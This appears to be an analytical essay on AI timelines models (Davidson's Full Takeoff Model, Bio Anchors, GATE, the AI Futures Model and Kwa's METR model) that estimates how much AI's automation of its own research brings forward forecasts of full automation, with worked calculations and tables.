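Epoch AI's code includes a command that runs the Monte Carlo with a user's own parameters and correlations. The instructions list no setting that switches automation off, so the analyst would probably have to edit the model itself. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions. To isolate the research feedback, the analyst would remove AI labour from the two for hardware and software research and leave it in the third.

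The rest of the model would have to stay the same. Investment should still jump when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, even if it automates no research tasks. Otherwise, the measured effect of feedback would include some of the effect of spending. Both runs should also use the same allowance for longer thinking time. Because the published pages include results from more than one version of the model, the analyst should first check that the unedited code reproduces the median of 2043.3.

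Repeating the pair of runs with weaker correlations between parameters would also be useful. Davidson thinks he probably made the correlations too strong, which gives too many simulations where everything is fast or everything is slow. If so, the 29% may be too high, because it comes from the fast end of the distribution.

### Shares that do not add up to 100%

The 29% can't be split neatly into parts due to the feedback, spending and the training requirement, because automation and human investment multiply each other's effect on research. How much each contributes depends on whether the other is present.

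Suppose that at the start of 2031 developers are three orders of magnitude short of full automation, and that without rising investment or the feedback they gain a quarter of an order of magnitude a year. Suppose also that rising investment and the feedback each double that pace.

| | Three orders of magnitude to go | One and a half to go |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2043 | 2037 |
| Rising investment only | 2037 | 2034 |
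| Feedback only | 2037 | 2034 |
| Both | 2034 | Mid-2032 |

With three orders of magnitude to go, the feedback brings full automation forward by six years if investment is not rising and by three years if it is. Full automation arrives before 2036 only with both the feedback and rising investment. Removing either one therefore makes it appear responsible for the whole result, so the two shares add up to 200%.

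With half the distance to go, removing either feedback still leaves full automation in 2034, so neither appears to contribute to the probability of automation by 2036. But removing both delays it until 2037. A Monte Carlo includes simulations like this one, others in which the separate contributions add up to more than the joint effect, and many in which the feedback doesn't change whether automation arrives by 2036. The separate shares can therefore add up to more or less than the effect of removing all the feedback at once.

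The effect of the feedback also depends on the training requirement. The table below uses the central estimates of the delay, which are three years in the standard version and two years with the lower requirement.

| Probability of full automation by 2036 | Without the research feedback | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training requirement | 21% | 29% |
| Lower training requirement | 51% | 57% |

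Adding the feedback and lowering the training requirement together raise the probability of full automation by 2036 from 21% to 57%, a rise of 36 points. If the feedback is added first, it contributes eight or nine points and the lower requirement contributes 27. If the requirement is lowered first, that contributes 30 points and the feedback contributes six. The order changes the feedback's contribution by about a third, but the training requirement matters several times as much in either order.

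The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all possible orders. It attributes about seven of the 36 points to the feedback. That number is useful for dividing credit among assumptions. For a forecaster who accepts the rest of Davidson's model and doubts only the feedback, the right figure is the drop from 29% to 21% when the feedback alone is removed.

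### Cotra's probabilities for 2036

Bio Anchors offers a partial check because it is a similar model without the feedback. It gives a probability of about 17% that by 2036 somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra's own estimate in 2020 was 15%. Both figures are consistent with Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts, which puts the Bio Anchors probability at 8% for 2030 and 47% for 2050. Cotra singled out 2036 because Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had argued in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

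Subtracting 15% or 17% from Davidson's 29% does not isolate the effect of the feedback, partly because Davidson set a harder target. That target requires ten times as much effective compute, which would take about two and a half more years to reach at the growth rates in Bio Anchors for the early 2030s. The comparable Bio Anchors probability is therefore the one for mid-2033, about 13%.

That leaves a gap of about 16 points between the two models, which comes from both the feedback and Davidson's other changes. In his model, training budgets grow faster, longer thinking time can replace some training, and there is less weight on the possibility that training needs more computation than evolution did. Each of these changes should raise the probability. But if removing the feedback delayed full automation by six years, the probability would fall to 11%, and the other changes would seem to have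 lowered it by about two points. If the delay were three years, they would seem to have raised it by about eight points, which is more plausible. This check is weak, though, because Davidson's model also includes complications that push full automation later, and these could have outweighed the other changes.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised the 2036 estimate from 15% to 35% and lists the reasons roughly in order of importance. The first three are an easier target, less need for AI that learns new skills efficiently, and more weight on the idea that scaled-up language models might be enough. AI that automates part of AI research appears only within the fourth, alongside growing investment in research.

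One of the smaller reasons is that Cotra had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At the rates of progress in Bio Anchors, correcting this brings every date forward by about two and a half years, which adds roughly five percentage points to the probability for 2036 even without the feedback.

The easier target also changes what the 35% refers to. In 2020 Cotra meant AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 it seemed enough to her for AI to automate most of the work of developing AI, because progress would then be many times faster and the rest would soon follow. For instance, if AI developers would have needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times as fast would cut that to one. Because the research feedback is part of how the event is defined, the 35%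 is closer to a probability that a very strong feedback will have begun by 2036 than to a probability of full automation, and it can't serve as a forecast that leaves the feedback out.

### After December 2026

All these probabilities include simulations in which full automation had arrived by December 2026. Such simulations make up about 4% of the standard set and nearly 10% of the set with the lower training requirement, based on interpolation between the published dates. Dropping them and rescaling the rest lowers the 2036 probability from 29% to 27% in the standard version and from 57% to 52% with the lower requirement.

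The same correction has less effect on a forecast without the feedback, because fewer of its simulations finish so early. Without the feedback, the standard version stays at 20% or 21%, and the version with the lower requirement falls from 51% to between 47% and 50%. The feedback's contribution shrinks to about six percentage points in the standard version and to between two and five points with the lower requirement. It shrinks because the correction removes the chance of full automation before the end of 2026, which the feedback had increased.

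Dropping the failed simulations uses only one fact about the years since 2023. A fuller update would also give more weight to the simulations that best predicted how quickly computation and algorithms improved, and that would shift the estimate in the opposite direction. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold.

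## The feedback's share when compute and algorithms grow faster

Effective compute has grown much faster than Davidson expected in 2023, which brings full automation closer whether or not AI helps with research. An early 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model moved the playground's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2028. With the same inputs but no research feedback, the date would be between late 2029 and 2032. The feedback still saves time, but in this version full automation by 2036 no longer depends on it.

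### The 2025 update

In the playground's original settings, the effective compute of the largest training run grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI later measured growth of about 12-fold a year, with training runs using four to five times as much physical computation each year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient. The forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows in orders of magnitude, and by that measure growth was 2.7 times as fast as the model assumed (1.08 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.40).

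The update also lowered the training requirement. It assumes that companies could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks with the best systems of late 2024, and that those systems took about 10^27 effective FLOP to train. Davidson's central assumptions put two orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do 20%, and another four, the effective FLOP gap, between 20% and 100%. Starting from 2.5% leaves about 5.3 orders of magnitude, so the requirement falls from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32.

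| Date of full automation in the playground | Training requirement of 10^36 | Training requirement of 2 × 10^32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth of inputs | 2040 | 2032 |
| Faster growth of inputs | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth saves about five years with the original requirement but only about three with the lower one, because less growth is needed to reach it.

### The same inputs without the feedback

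Without the feedback, the simplest assumption is that effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. Growing from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32, an increase of 5.3 orders of magnitude, then takes about 4.9 years. If that growth begins at the start of 2025, full automation comes at the end of 2029, about a year later than in the simulation.

That comparison understates the feedback, because the simulation's inputs don't grow 12-fold a year for long. For a requirement of 10^36, the same calculation puts full automation in early 2033, but the simulation puts it in late 2034 even with the feedback included. AI's help cannot have delayed full automation, so human-driven growth in the simulation must be slower than 12-fold a year. Consistent with this, effective compute in the simulation rises by about five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2028, an average of only sevenfold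 a year.

A cap in the model probably explains the difference. The update makes training runs larger by raising their share of the world's chips faster, but the model caps that share at 10%. The update lists no change to this cap, which developers reach in about 2029 with the original settings and would reach in about 2025 at the new rate. After that, the chip supply grows by about 25% a year, hardware efficiency grows by 35% to 60%, and algorithmic efficiency triples, for combined growth of five- to sixfold a year. At that pace, people alone would reach 2 × 10^32 in about 2032, and the feedback would save more than three years.

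The update itself estimates that AI's help with research brings full automation one to two years earlier. This estimate is for scenarios whose dates come from spreadsheets rather than the simulation. The spreadsheets leave out AI's help with research until roughly the last year before full automation, when the update adds a speedup by hand. In the central scenario, AI can do 10% of research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and everything by the end of 2028. Without the final speedup, the largest training run in 2029 would use about 5 × 10^31 effective FLOP. The update treats this as nearly enough, although it is a quarter of the requirement and closing the gap would take most of another year.

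The simulation's last year gives another estimate of the saving. Effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, roughly 2.5 of them before it. Human effort would supply between 0.7 and 1.1 of those 2.5. AI supplies the rest, which is worth 1.3 to 2.4 years of ordinary growth.

Without the feedback, all these estimates put full automation between late 2029 and 2032. Removing the feedback would therefore not push the central date past 2036 for a forecaster who accepts both of the update's changes.

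### Why faster growth leaves the feedback less to do

AI's help with research saves less time when human research effort is growing quickly, because people would soon have supplied the same extra input themselves. To reproduce a threefold yearly gain in algorithms, the update kept software returns at 1.25 and made research input grow 2.4-fold a year. Doubling research input saved 2.8 years at Davidson's growth rate of 25% a year, but it saves less than ten months at the update's rate. AI that does 20% of research tasks now puts software three to nine months ahead, compared with up to 2.7 years before the update.

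This result assumes that progress was faster because input grew faster. Computation for experiments may well have grown 2.4-fold a year, but the number of researchers probably did not. If total input grew only 1.5-fold a year, threefold annual progress would imply software returns of about 2.7. Each research task that AI took over would then bring more progress, and the feedback would matter more than it does in the update.

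The feedback's effect on the chance of full automation by 2036 also depends on the training requirement. In Davidson's best-guess run, AI crosses the four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% of tasks in five years. Human investment alone would cover about 1.7 of them in that time, so automation supplies the other 2.3, of which research accounts for about two. Below are estimates of the highest training requirement that developers can meet by the start of 2036 if the feedback always adds two orders of magnitude. They start from 10^27 in 2025 and are not simulation results.

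| Growth of effective compute from human effort | Highest requirement met without the feedback | With the feedback | Years the feedback saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 10^31.4 | 10^33.4 | 5.0 |
| 5.5-fold a year | 10^35.1 | 10^37.1 | 2.7 |
| 12-fold a year | 10^38.9 | 10^40.9 | 1.9 |

The feedback changes whether full automation arrives by 2036 only when the training requirement lies between the values in the second and third columns. The update's 2 × 10^32 is in that range only at the slowest growth rate. Davidson's original 10^36 is in it at 5.5-fold growth, so someone who accepts faster inputs but rejects the lower requirement could still conclude that full automation by 2036 depends on the feedback. The last row requires 12-fold growth to continue until 2036, and if computation grows more slowly after 2030, the result moves towards the row above.

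The update includes no Monte Carlo simulation, so it gives no new probability for 2036. For illustration, if training requirements followed a bell curve centered on 2 × 10^32 with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the feedback would account for about 40% of the 2036 probability at 2.5-fold growth, 13% at 5.5-fold and 1% at 12-fold. These shares are probably too high, because the same method gives about 30% for Davidson's lower training requirement, whereas the published dates suggest about 10%. The steep fall in the share as growth speeds up is more reliable.

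In the update's conservative scenario, the feedback probably does decide whether full automation arrives by 2036. The scenario assumes that AI could do only 1% of research tasks in 2024, widens the gap between 1% and 100% to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute, and slows the growth of computation and algorithms to 1.5-fold a year each by the early 2030s. Effective compute then grows 2.25-fold a year, so each order of magnitude takes nearly three years. Full automation still arrives around 2035 or 2036, but only because AI speeds up algorithmic progress at the end.

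### How much depends on the 2.5%

The evidence that AI could automate 2.5% of research tasks in 2024 is indirect. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human researchers who worked for roughly four hours. With more time, people improved much more than AI did. Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed expected software engineering to drive automation in the short term, ahead of tasks such as coming up with hypotheses. The update adds a check based on price. Automating 1% of the work of a researcher paid $500,000 a year would be worth about $400 a month, which researchers would plausibly pay for AI tools.

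None of this measures the share of tasks that AI could take over, as Davidson defines it. Benchmark problems are self-contained and easy to score, and a researcher may pay for a tool that helps with many tasks even if it completes none of them. The update therefore gives 1% to 10% as a plausible range but allows that the true share could be 0.25% or 15%.

An error in the share matters less than one might expect. The table applies the update's method to other values. The dates are for the case with no feedback.

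| Share of research tasks AI could do in late 2024 | Implied training requirement | Full automation at 5.5-fold growth | Full automation at 12-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 10^33.9 | 2034 | 2031 |
| 1% | 10^33 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 2.5% | 10^32.3 | 2032 | 2029 |
| 10% | 10^31.5 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Not used (Davidson's original requirement) | 10^36 | 2037 | 2033 |

If the share is ten times smaller than the update assumes, full automation arrives only about two years later. The dates in the first four rows don't depend on the estimate that the systems of 2024 took 10^27 effective FLOP, which rests partly on guesses from the prices companies charged. If those systems took three times as much, the requirement would also be three times as high, and the ratio between the two would stay the same.

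The distance to full automation is the weaker assumption. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson interpolates between the training requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, but the update starts from a share far below 20%. If AI could do 1% of tasks in 2024 and the full distance is eight orders of magnitude, 5.5-fold annual growth brings full automation in late 2035 without the feedback. With slightly slower growth, full automation by 2036 would again depend on the feedback.

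The update also uses a share of research tasks to set the requirement for every task in the economy. If research tasks need only a third as much effective compute as other tasks, the requirement for the whole economy should be about 6 × 10^32, which adds five to eight months.

The update's aggressive scenario, with a share of 10%, a narrower gap and no slowdown, predicted full automation by the end of 2026. It had not happened by December of that year. This counts against the most extreme combination of inputs but gives little evidence about the central one.

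### GATE, a model without AI researchers

Epoch AI's successor to the Full Takeoff Model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025), combines effective compute with a standard economic growth model. AI does no research in it, so it offers a different test. With its median parameters, it reaches full automation in 2034.

The training requirement in *GATE* is 10^36.5 effective FLOP by default, slightly higher than Davidson's. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. That figure includes decades of ordinary computerisation, so it isn't comparable with the update's 2.5%. From about 10^30.6 effective FLOP, the share rises by roughly 15 percentage points per order of magnitude until it reaches 100%.

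A hypothetical planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner aims to maximise people's consumption over time, giving less weight to future consumption. Costs rise steeply when the chip supply expands fast, and about 30% of the existing stock wears out each year.

Research depends on money, not on who does the work. For software, the equation is

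growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much faster progress goes when spending rises. AI therefore affects research only by enlarging the economy that pays for it. The equations contain no step in which AI takes over research tasks, though some accounts group this model with Davidson's as one that does. Epoch AI argues that users can represent more or less automated research by changing λ.

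Even extra money has little immediate effect at the default settings. Epoch AI set λ at 0.14 by multiplying two numbers. The first is an estimate of 0.4 for the effect of more research labour, based mainly on the chess program Stockfish. The second is 0.35, because Epoch assumed that labour input grows only about 0.35 times as fast as spending. With λ at 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by 10%, and a tenfold increase speeds it up by 38%. In the long run, each doubling of spending produces about 0.44 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, compared with 1.25 for each doubling of research input in Davidson's model.

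The model reaches full automation early for reasons other than the feedback. Longer thinking time can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is enough. To get from 5 × 10^25 in 2025 to that level by 2034, effective compute has to grow seven- to eightfold a year. Algorithms initially improve by 70% a year. If that pace held, they would supply less than three of the 8.3 orders of magnitude needed, and chips and spending would have to supply the rest.

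Investment can therefore replace the research feedback, at least if investors behave like the planner, which real investors may not. The planner counts all the benefits of research, including those that go to competitors, and by default knows in advance how much computation full automation needs. *GATE* has optional settings that weaken both assumptions. One cuts research investment, by default to an eighth, to reflect benefits that a company cannot capture. With λ at 0.14, that cut by itself slows research by only about a quarter. The other setting lets the planner believe that automation might stop short of 100%, which makes heavy spending on chips less attractive and could delay full automation more than the first setting does.

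The 2034 date isn't directly comparable with the estimate of about 2051 for Davidson's model without automation, since the two models differ in investment, thinking time and the returns to research. *GATE* suggests varying λ and φ as an experiment and allows λ to range from 0.0625 to 1, but gives no dates for such runs. These runs would not isolate the feedback, because a higher λ makes research more responsive to money from the first year of the simulation, whereas the feedback grows as AI takes over more of the work.

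## The same feedback in models anchored to measured AI abilities

*GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model both take their training requirements from a series of estimates that was originally based on the human brain. Two newer models start from what AI systems can already do. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model in December 2025, and Thomas Kwa of METR published a much smaller model in February 2026. Both include the research feedback, but their forecast dates depend more on assumptions about how quickly AI's abilities grow than on the feedback.

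### From brains to time horizons

The AI Futures Model originally based its training requirement on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has grown roughly exponentially for years. The model first simulates recent history as if people had done all the research, which gives a level of effective compute for each date. It matches these levels with METR's measurements to find how the horizon grows with effective compute, then extends the curve until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The effective compute at that point is the training requirement, as 10^36 FLOP is in Davidson's model.

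Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Among the modellers, Eli Lifland set it at about 125 years of human work, while Daniel Kokotajlo set it at three years and later at one. The shape of the horizon's growth curve is also disputed. The modellers expect each doubling to be easier than the last, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, replacing that accelerating curve with a plain exponential delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it did in the most recent data at the time, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 even with the plain exponential.

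Before the Automated Coder arrives, most of the feedback comes from coding. AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, and the model combines those tasks with the same CES equation that Davidson uses, but with ρ at −2 instead of −0.5. When AI does half the tasks, it can therefore multiply coding labour by at most 2.8, compared with 8 under Davidson's value. The model then takes roughly the square root of this figure to allow for duplicated work, leaving about 1.7. The need for computing power to run experiments reduces it further.

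Later, the feedback increasingly comes from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The modellers' closest milestone to full automation is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is somewhat easier to reach than Davidson's full automation, because the model requires AI that could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States but only enough computation to do a tenth of them at once.

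### Why the AI 2027 date moved by five years

The AI Futures Project published an earlier timelines model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. That model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, which would match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With median parameters, the forecast was January 2027 if growth in the horizon accelerated and September 2028 if it stayed exponential. The December 2025 model, also with median parameters, gave December 2031.

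The modellers divided the five years between January 2027 and December 2031 into four parts:

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Weaker feedback before AI can do all coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computation and staff | 1 year |
| Computation for experiments included as an input to research | 1 year |

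The first row corrects two errors. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of software research and then stopped improving, the old model had algorithms improving twice as fast forever, whereas in Davidson's model the speed-up would fade. The modellers had not realised they were assuming a permanent speed-up.

The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research while it was still far from a superhuman coder. AI halfway to that point, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, was meant to provide the square root of the final speedup. If a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, AI at the halfway point would make it three times as fast. A bug raised these intermediate speedups above their intended values, which explains about half the difference between the two models' early speedups. The other half arises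 because the new model interpolates more cautiously between present-day AI and the superhuman coder.

The last row of the table probably also includes some weakening of the feedback, because extra AI labour achieves less once experiments need computation. Part of that row's year therefore belongs with the first two rows. The breakdown shows that overstating early help from AI can make a forecast two or more years earlier. But because it compares two models without switching the feedback off in either, we can't tell from it how much the December 2031 date still depends on that help.

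### The 2026 updates

The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the feedback. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed as reasons a revised version of METR's measurements, results from newer AI systems and a shorter estimated doubling time for horizons. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also shortened the required horizon from three years to one after seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was.

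In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made coding uplift their preferred anchor. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecasters found it easier to judge what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would need. A short formula gives the idea:

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1)]

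Subtracting 1 from the uplift leaves only the extra speed that comes from AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. Kokotajlo thought the present uplift could be as low as about 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030.

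The formula has no separate term for AI's help with research, so it includes any acceleration from AI only as part of the measured doubling time. The full model adds further acceleration, and it uses the present uplift and its doubling time to calculate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Users can also anchor the model to the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

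| Forecaster | Median date for the Automated Coder, December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate slowdowns. They are the forecasters' overall judgements, which adjust the model's output. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because each forecaster chose the uncertain parameters for all three methods. The forecasters still disagree widely about how late an Automated Coder could arrive. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance of one by April 2030, but Halstead reaches 90% only in 2050 and Lifland in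 2070.

Two technical changes in August concerned the feedback. The model now includes the time developers need to train a new system before they can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The modellers also stopped assuming that people alone were responsible for the current pace of progress. Under that assumption, the model underestimated how much effective compute had produced the recent gains in ability. It then added AI's help to future growth, in effect counting some of that help twice. Both corrections slow the forecast, but the modelled feedback may have been too weak. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) noted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's August version had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now inferred from METR's estimates.

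### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see what any one assumption does. Kwa reduced them to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which took about 15 hours of work. The model consists of two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E])

S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ is how fast it increases. C is computation, so C × S is effective compute. L is human research labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The logistic function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of these tasks.

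In this feedback, better algorithms increase C × S, which raises f. Research labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f), so it grows as f rises. This multiplier is the limit given by Amdahl's law and is also Davidson's minimum multiplier.

METR (2026) describes the parameter ranges as educated guesses, based on other models and conversations with researchers.

| Quantity | Meaning | Range or assumption |
|---|---|---|
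| Growth of S in January 2026 | Pace of algorithmic progress | Fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | Share of research tasks AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5, an uplift of 1.33 to 2 |
| 1/v | Slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α + ζ | Combined returns to labour and computation | 0.8 to 1 |
| α/(α + ζ) | Labour's share of those returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| β | How quickly further improvements become harder | 0.3 to 1 |
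| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computation | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

The slowness of automation, 1/v, determines how much effective compute must grow for AI to take over further tasks. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks requires it to grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which is 4.5 at the bottom of the range, 17 in the middle and 67 at the top.

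Kwa deliberately made some assumptions that delay automation. AI never automates 100% of tasks, and plentiful work on one task cannot make up for scarce work on another. The equation for labour and computation tends to speed automation up, because it corresponds to a ρ of zero, which means enough extra labour can in principle always make up for a shortage of chips. The model also leaves out the wider economy and does not treat research taste as a separate skill.

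The median simulation passes 99% automation of AI research in 2032 (the note gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another). By 2035, most simulations have algorithms at least 1,000 times as efficient as in 2026 and research output 300 to 3,000 times as large. These forecasts cover only AI research. Full automation in Davidson's sense also includes all other cognitive work, and would probably come later.

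Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steep diminishing returns, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. To test this, Kwa varied one parameter at a time and drew the others from their ranges. The median date reached 2036 only when 1/v, which is higher when automation is slower, was above 3.6. Raising β, which is higher when returns diminish more steeply, to 0.9 moved the median only to 2034.

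### Freezing the automated share

The calculation below removes the feedback by holding f at its January 2026 value in the first equation, and it uses the middle of each range. AI still becomes able to do more tasks, but its growing abilities no longer speed up research. Kwa did not publish this test, and the dates come from solving the equations numerically.

The middle values are 0.375 for the starting share, 2.85 for 1/v, 0.65 for β, 0.21 for α and 0.69 for ζ. The ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it cannot is 0.6 when AI can do 37.5% of tasks and 99 when it can do 99%, which is 165 times as high. In the second equation, this ratio grows as effective compute to the power v, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2.1 million.

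With f frozen, research input depends only on people and chips. Until 2029, the yearly doubling of labour multiplies research input by 2^0.21, or 1.16, and the 2.6-fold growth of computation multiplies it by 2.6^0.69, or 1.93. Together they make it grow 2.24-fold a year. Setting efficiency and research input to 1 in January 2026, the first equation then gives

S^0.65 = 1 + 0.65 × ln 5 × (research input added up since January 2026)

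The factor ln 5, about 1.61, comes from S initially growing fivefold per year. By January 2029, the accumulated input equals 12.6 years of work at the 2026 rate. The right-hand side is then 14.2, so algorithms are 59 times as efficient as in 2026.

To restore the feedback, the research input at each moment is multiplied by (0.625/(1 − f))^0.21, where 0.625 is the share of tasks that people did in January 2026. By 2029 this factor is 1.43, and algorithms are 83 times as efficient instead of 59. The two versions then continue as follows:

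| Start of year | Computation, relative to 2026 | Algorithmic efficiency with f frozen | Algorithmic efficiency with f rising | Share of tasks AI can do, f frozen | Share of tasks AI can do, f rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2029 | 18 | 59 | 83 | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| 2031 | 70 | 470 | 920 | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 2033 | 260 | 2,500 | 6,900 | 98.5% | 99.0% |

(The fifth column shows what AI could do, although only the 2026 share affects research in that version.)

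AI passes 99% at the beginning of February 2033 with the feedback, and about nine months later, in late October, without it. Removing AI from research entirely, including from the 37.5% of tasks it already does, delays the date by only another six weeks.

The delay is short because labour has a small exponent, 0.21. As AI's share rises from 37.5% to 99%, people can put 62.5 times as much work into each remaining task, but this multiplies research input by only 2.4. Over the same period computation grows 280-fold, which multiplies research input by 48. In the long run, doubling research labour while holding computation fixed yields about a third (α/β) of a doubling in algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's software returns are 1.25, nearly four times as high, although his research input also includes some computation.

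Other values within Kwa's ranges change the date of 99% automation much more than they change the delay. Each row uses the middle of Kwa's range for any value not shown.

| Parameter values | 99% automation with the feedback | With f frozen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the middle | 2033.1 | 2033.8 | 9 months |
| Steep diminishing returns (β = 0.9) | 2034.8 | 2035.5 | 8 months |
| Slow automation (1/v = 3.6) | 2035.8 | 2036.7 | 10 months |
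| Slowest automation (1/v = 4.2) | 2038.2 | 2039.1 | 11 months |
| Slowest automation, mild diminishing returns and the highest weight on labour (1/v = 4.2, β = 0.3, α = 0.35, ζ = 0.65) | 2032.0 | 2033.5 | 18 months |

The third row is the only one in which the feedback determines whether AI can do 99% of research tasks by the start of 2036. The fourth row also qualifies Kwa's conclusion about later dates. Automation at the slow end of its range pushes the date past 2036 even with average diminishing returns, but a β of 0.9 alone does not.

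Computation matters far more than the feedback in this model. If algorithms stopped improving in 2026, the assumed growth of computation would still let AI do 99% of research tasks by about 2050. The model takes that growth as given, so AI that designed better chips or enlarged the economy would not change it, and the nine months measures only the feedback through software research. The feedback would also have a larger effect in a model where AI's research taste improved separately.

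The starting share may be slightly low. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagreed. The central run gives an uplift of 1.9 by mid-2026. A higher starting share would bring 99% automation closer but leave less time for the feedback to act.

### Lifland's objection

Lifland thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Lifland also doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the forecasts much more than measuring time horizons, because little was known about current uplift or how it was changing. Kwa agreed that an overall forecast should be more uncertain than the model's, and suggested building other simple models for cases where progress takes longer.

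Kwa still thought rough guesses about uplift could rule out some of the later dates. If AI could do 37.5% of research tasks at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier, then automation responds strongly to better AI, and very slow automation in the future is unlikely. Kwa also preferred to keep factors outside the model separate from its parameters, rather than widen their ranges to match an overall sense of uncertainty.

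The argument depends heavily on the share for 2025. Going from 20% to 37.5% multiplies the ratio of tasks AI can do to those it cannot by 2.4. If effective compute grew 13-fold that year, which is the model's pace for January 2026, then 1/v is 2.9, close to the middle of Kwa's range. If the 2025 share was 30%, the ratio grew only 1.4-fold and 1/v is 7.6, far above the range, which would put 99% automation long after 2036. Nobody had measured the share precisely enough to tell 20% from 30%, so Lifland's objection holds for the model as published. Lifland agreed, though, that direct measurements of uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

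## How much AI speeds up AI research in practice

Lifland and Kwa disagreed about how much AI was already helping its developers, which nobody had measured well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided better evidence in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This figure can't be used directly as the research multiplier in the Full Takeoff Model, because the multiplier covers only the research input that AI adds, and METR measured the progress that results from this input and several others.

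### From lines of code to faster progress

People describe AI's contribution to research with four quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Meaning | Relation to the research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Lines that AI produced, out of all lines | No fixed relation, because research involves more than coding and people still plan and check the code |
| Share of research tasks automated (x) | Work that people have handed over completely | Gives a multiplier between 1/(1 − x) and, at Davidson's ρ, 1/(1 − x)^3 |
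| Uplift to a worker | Value of a person's work with AI, divided by its value without AI | Roughly equals the multiplier if every researcher gets the same uplift |
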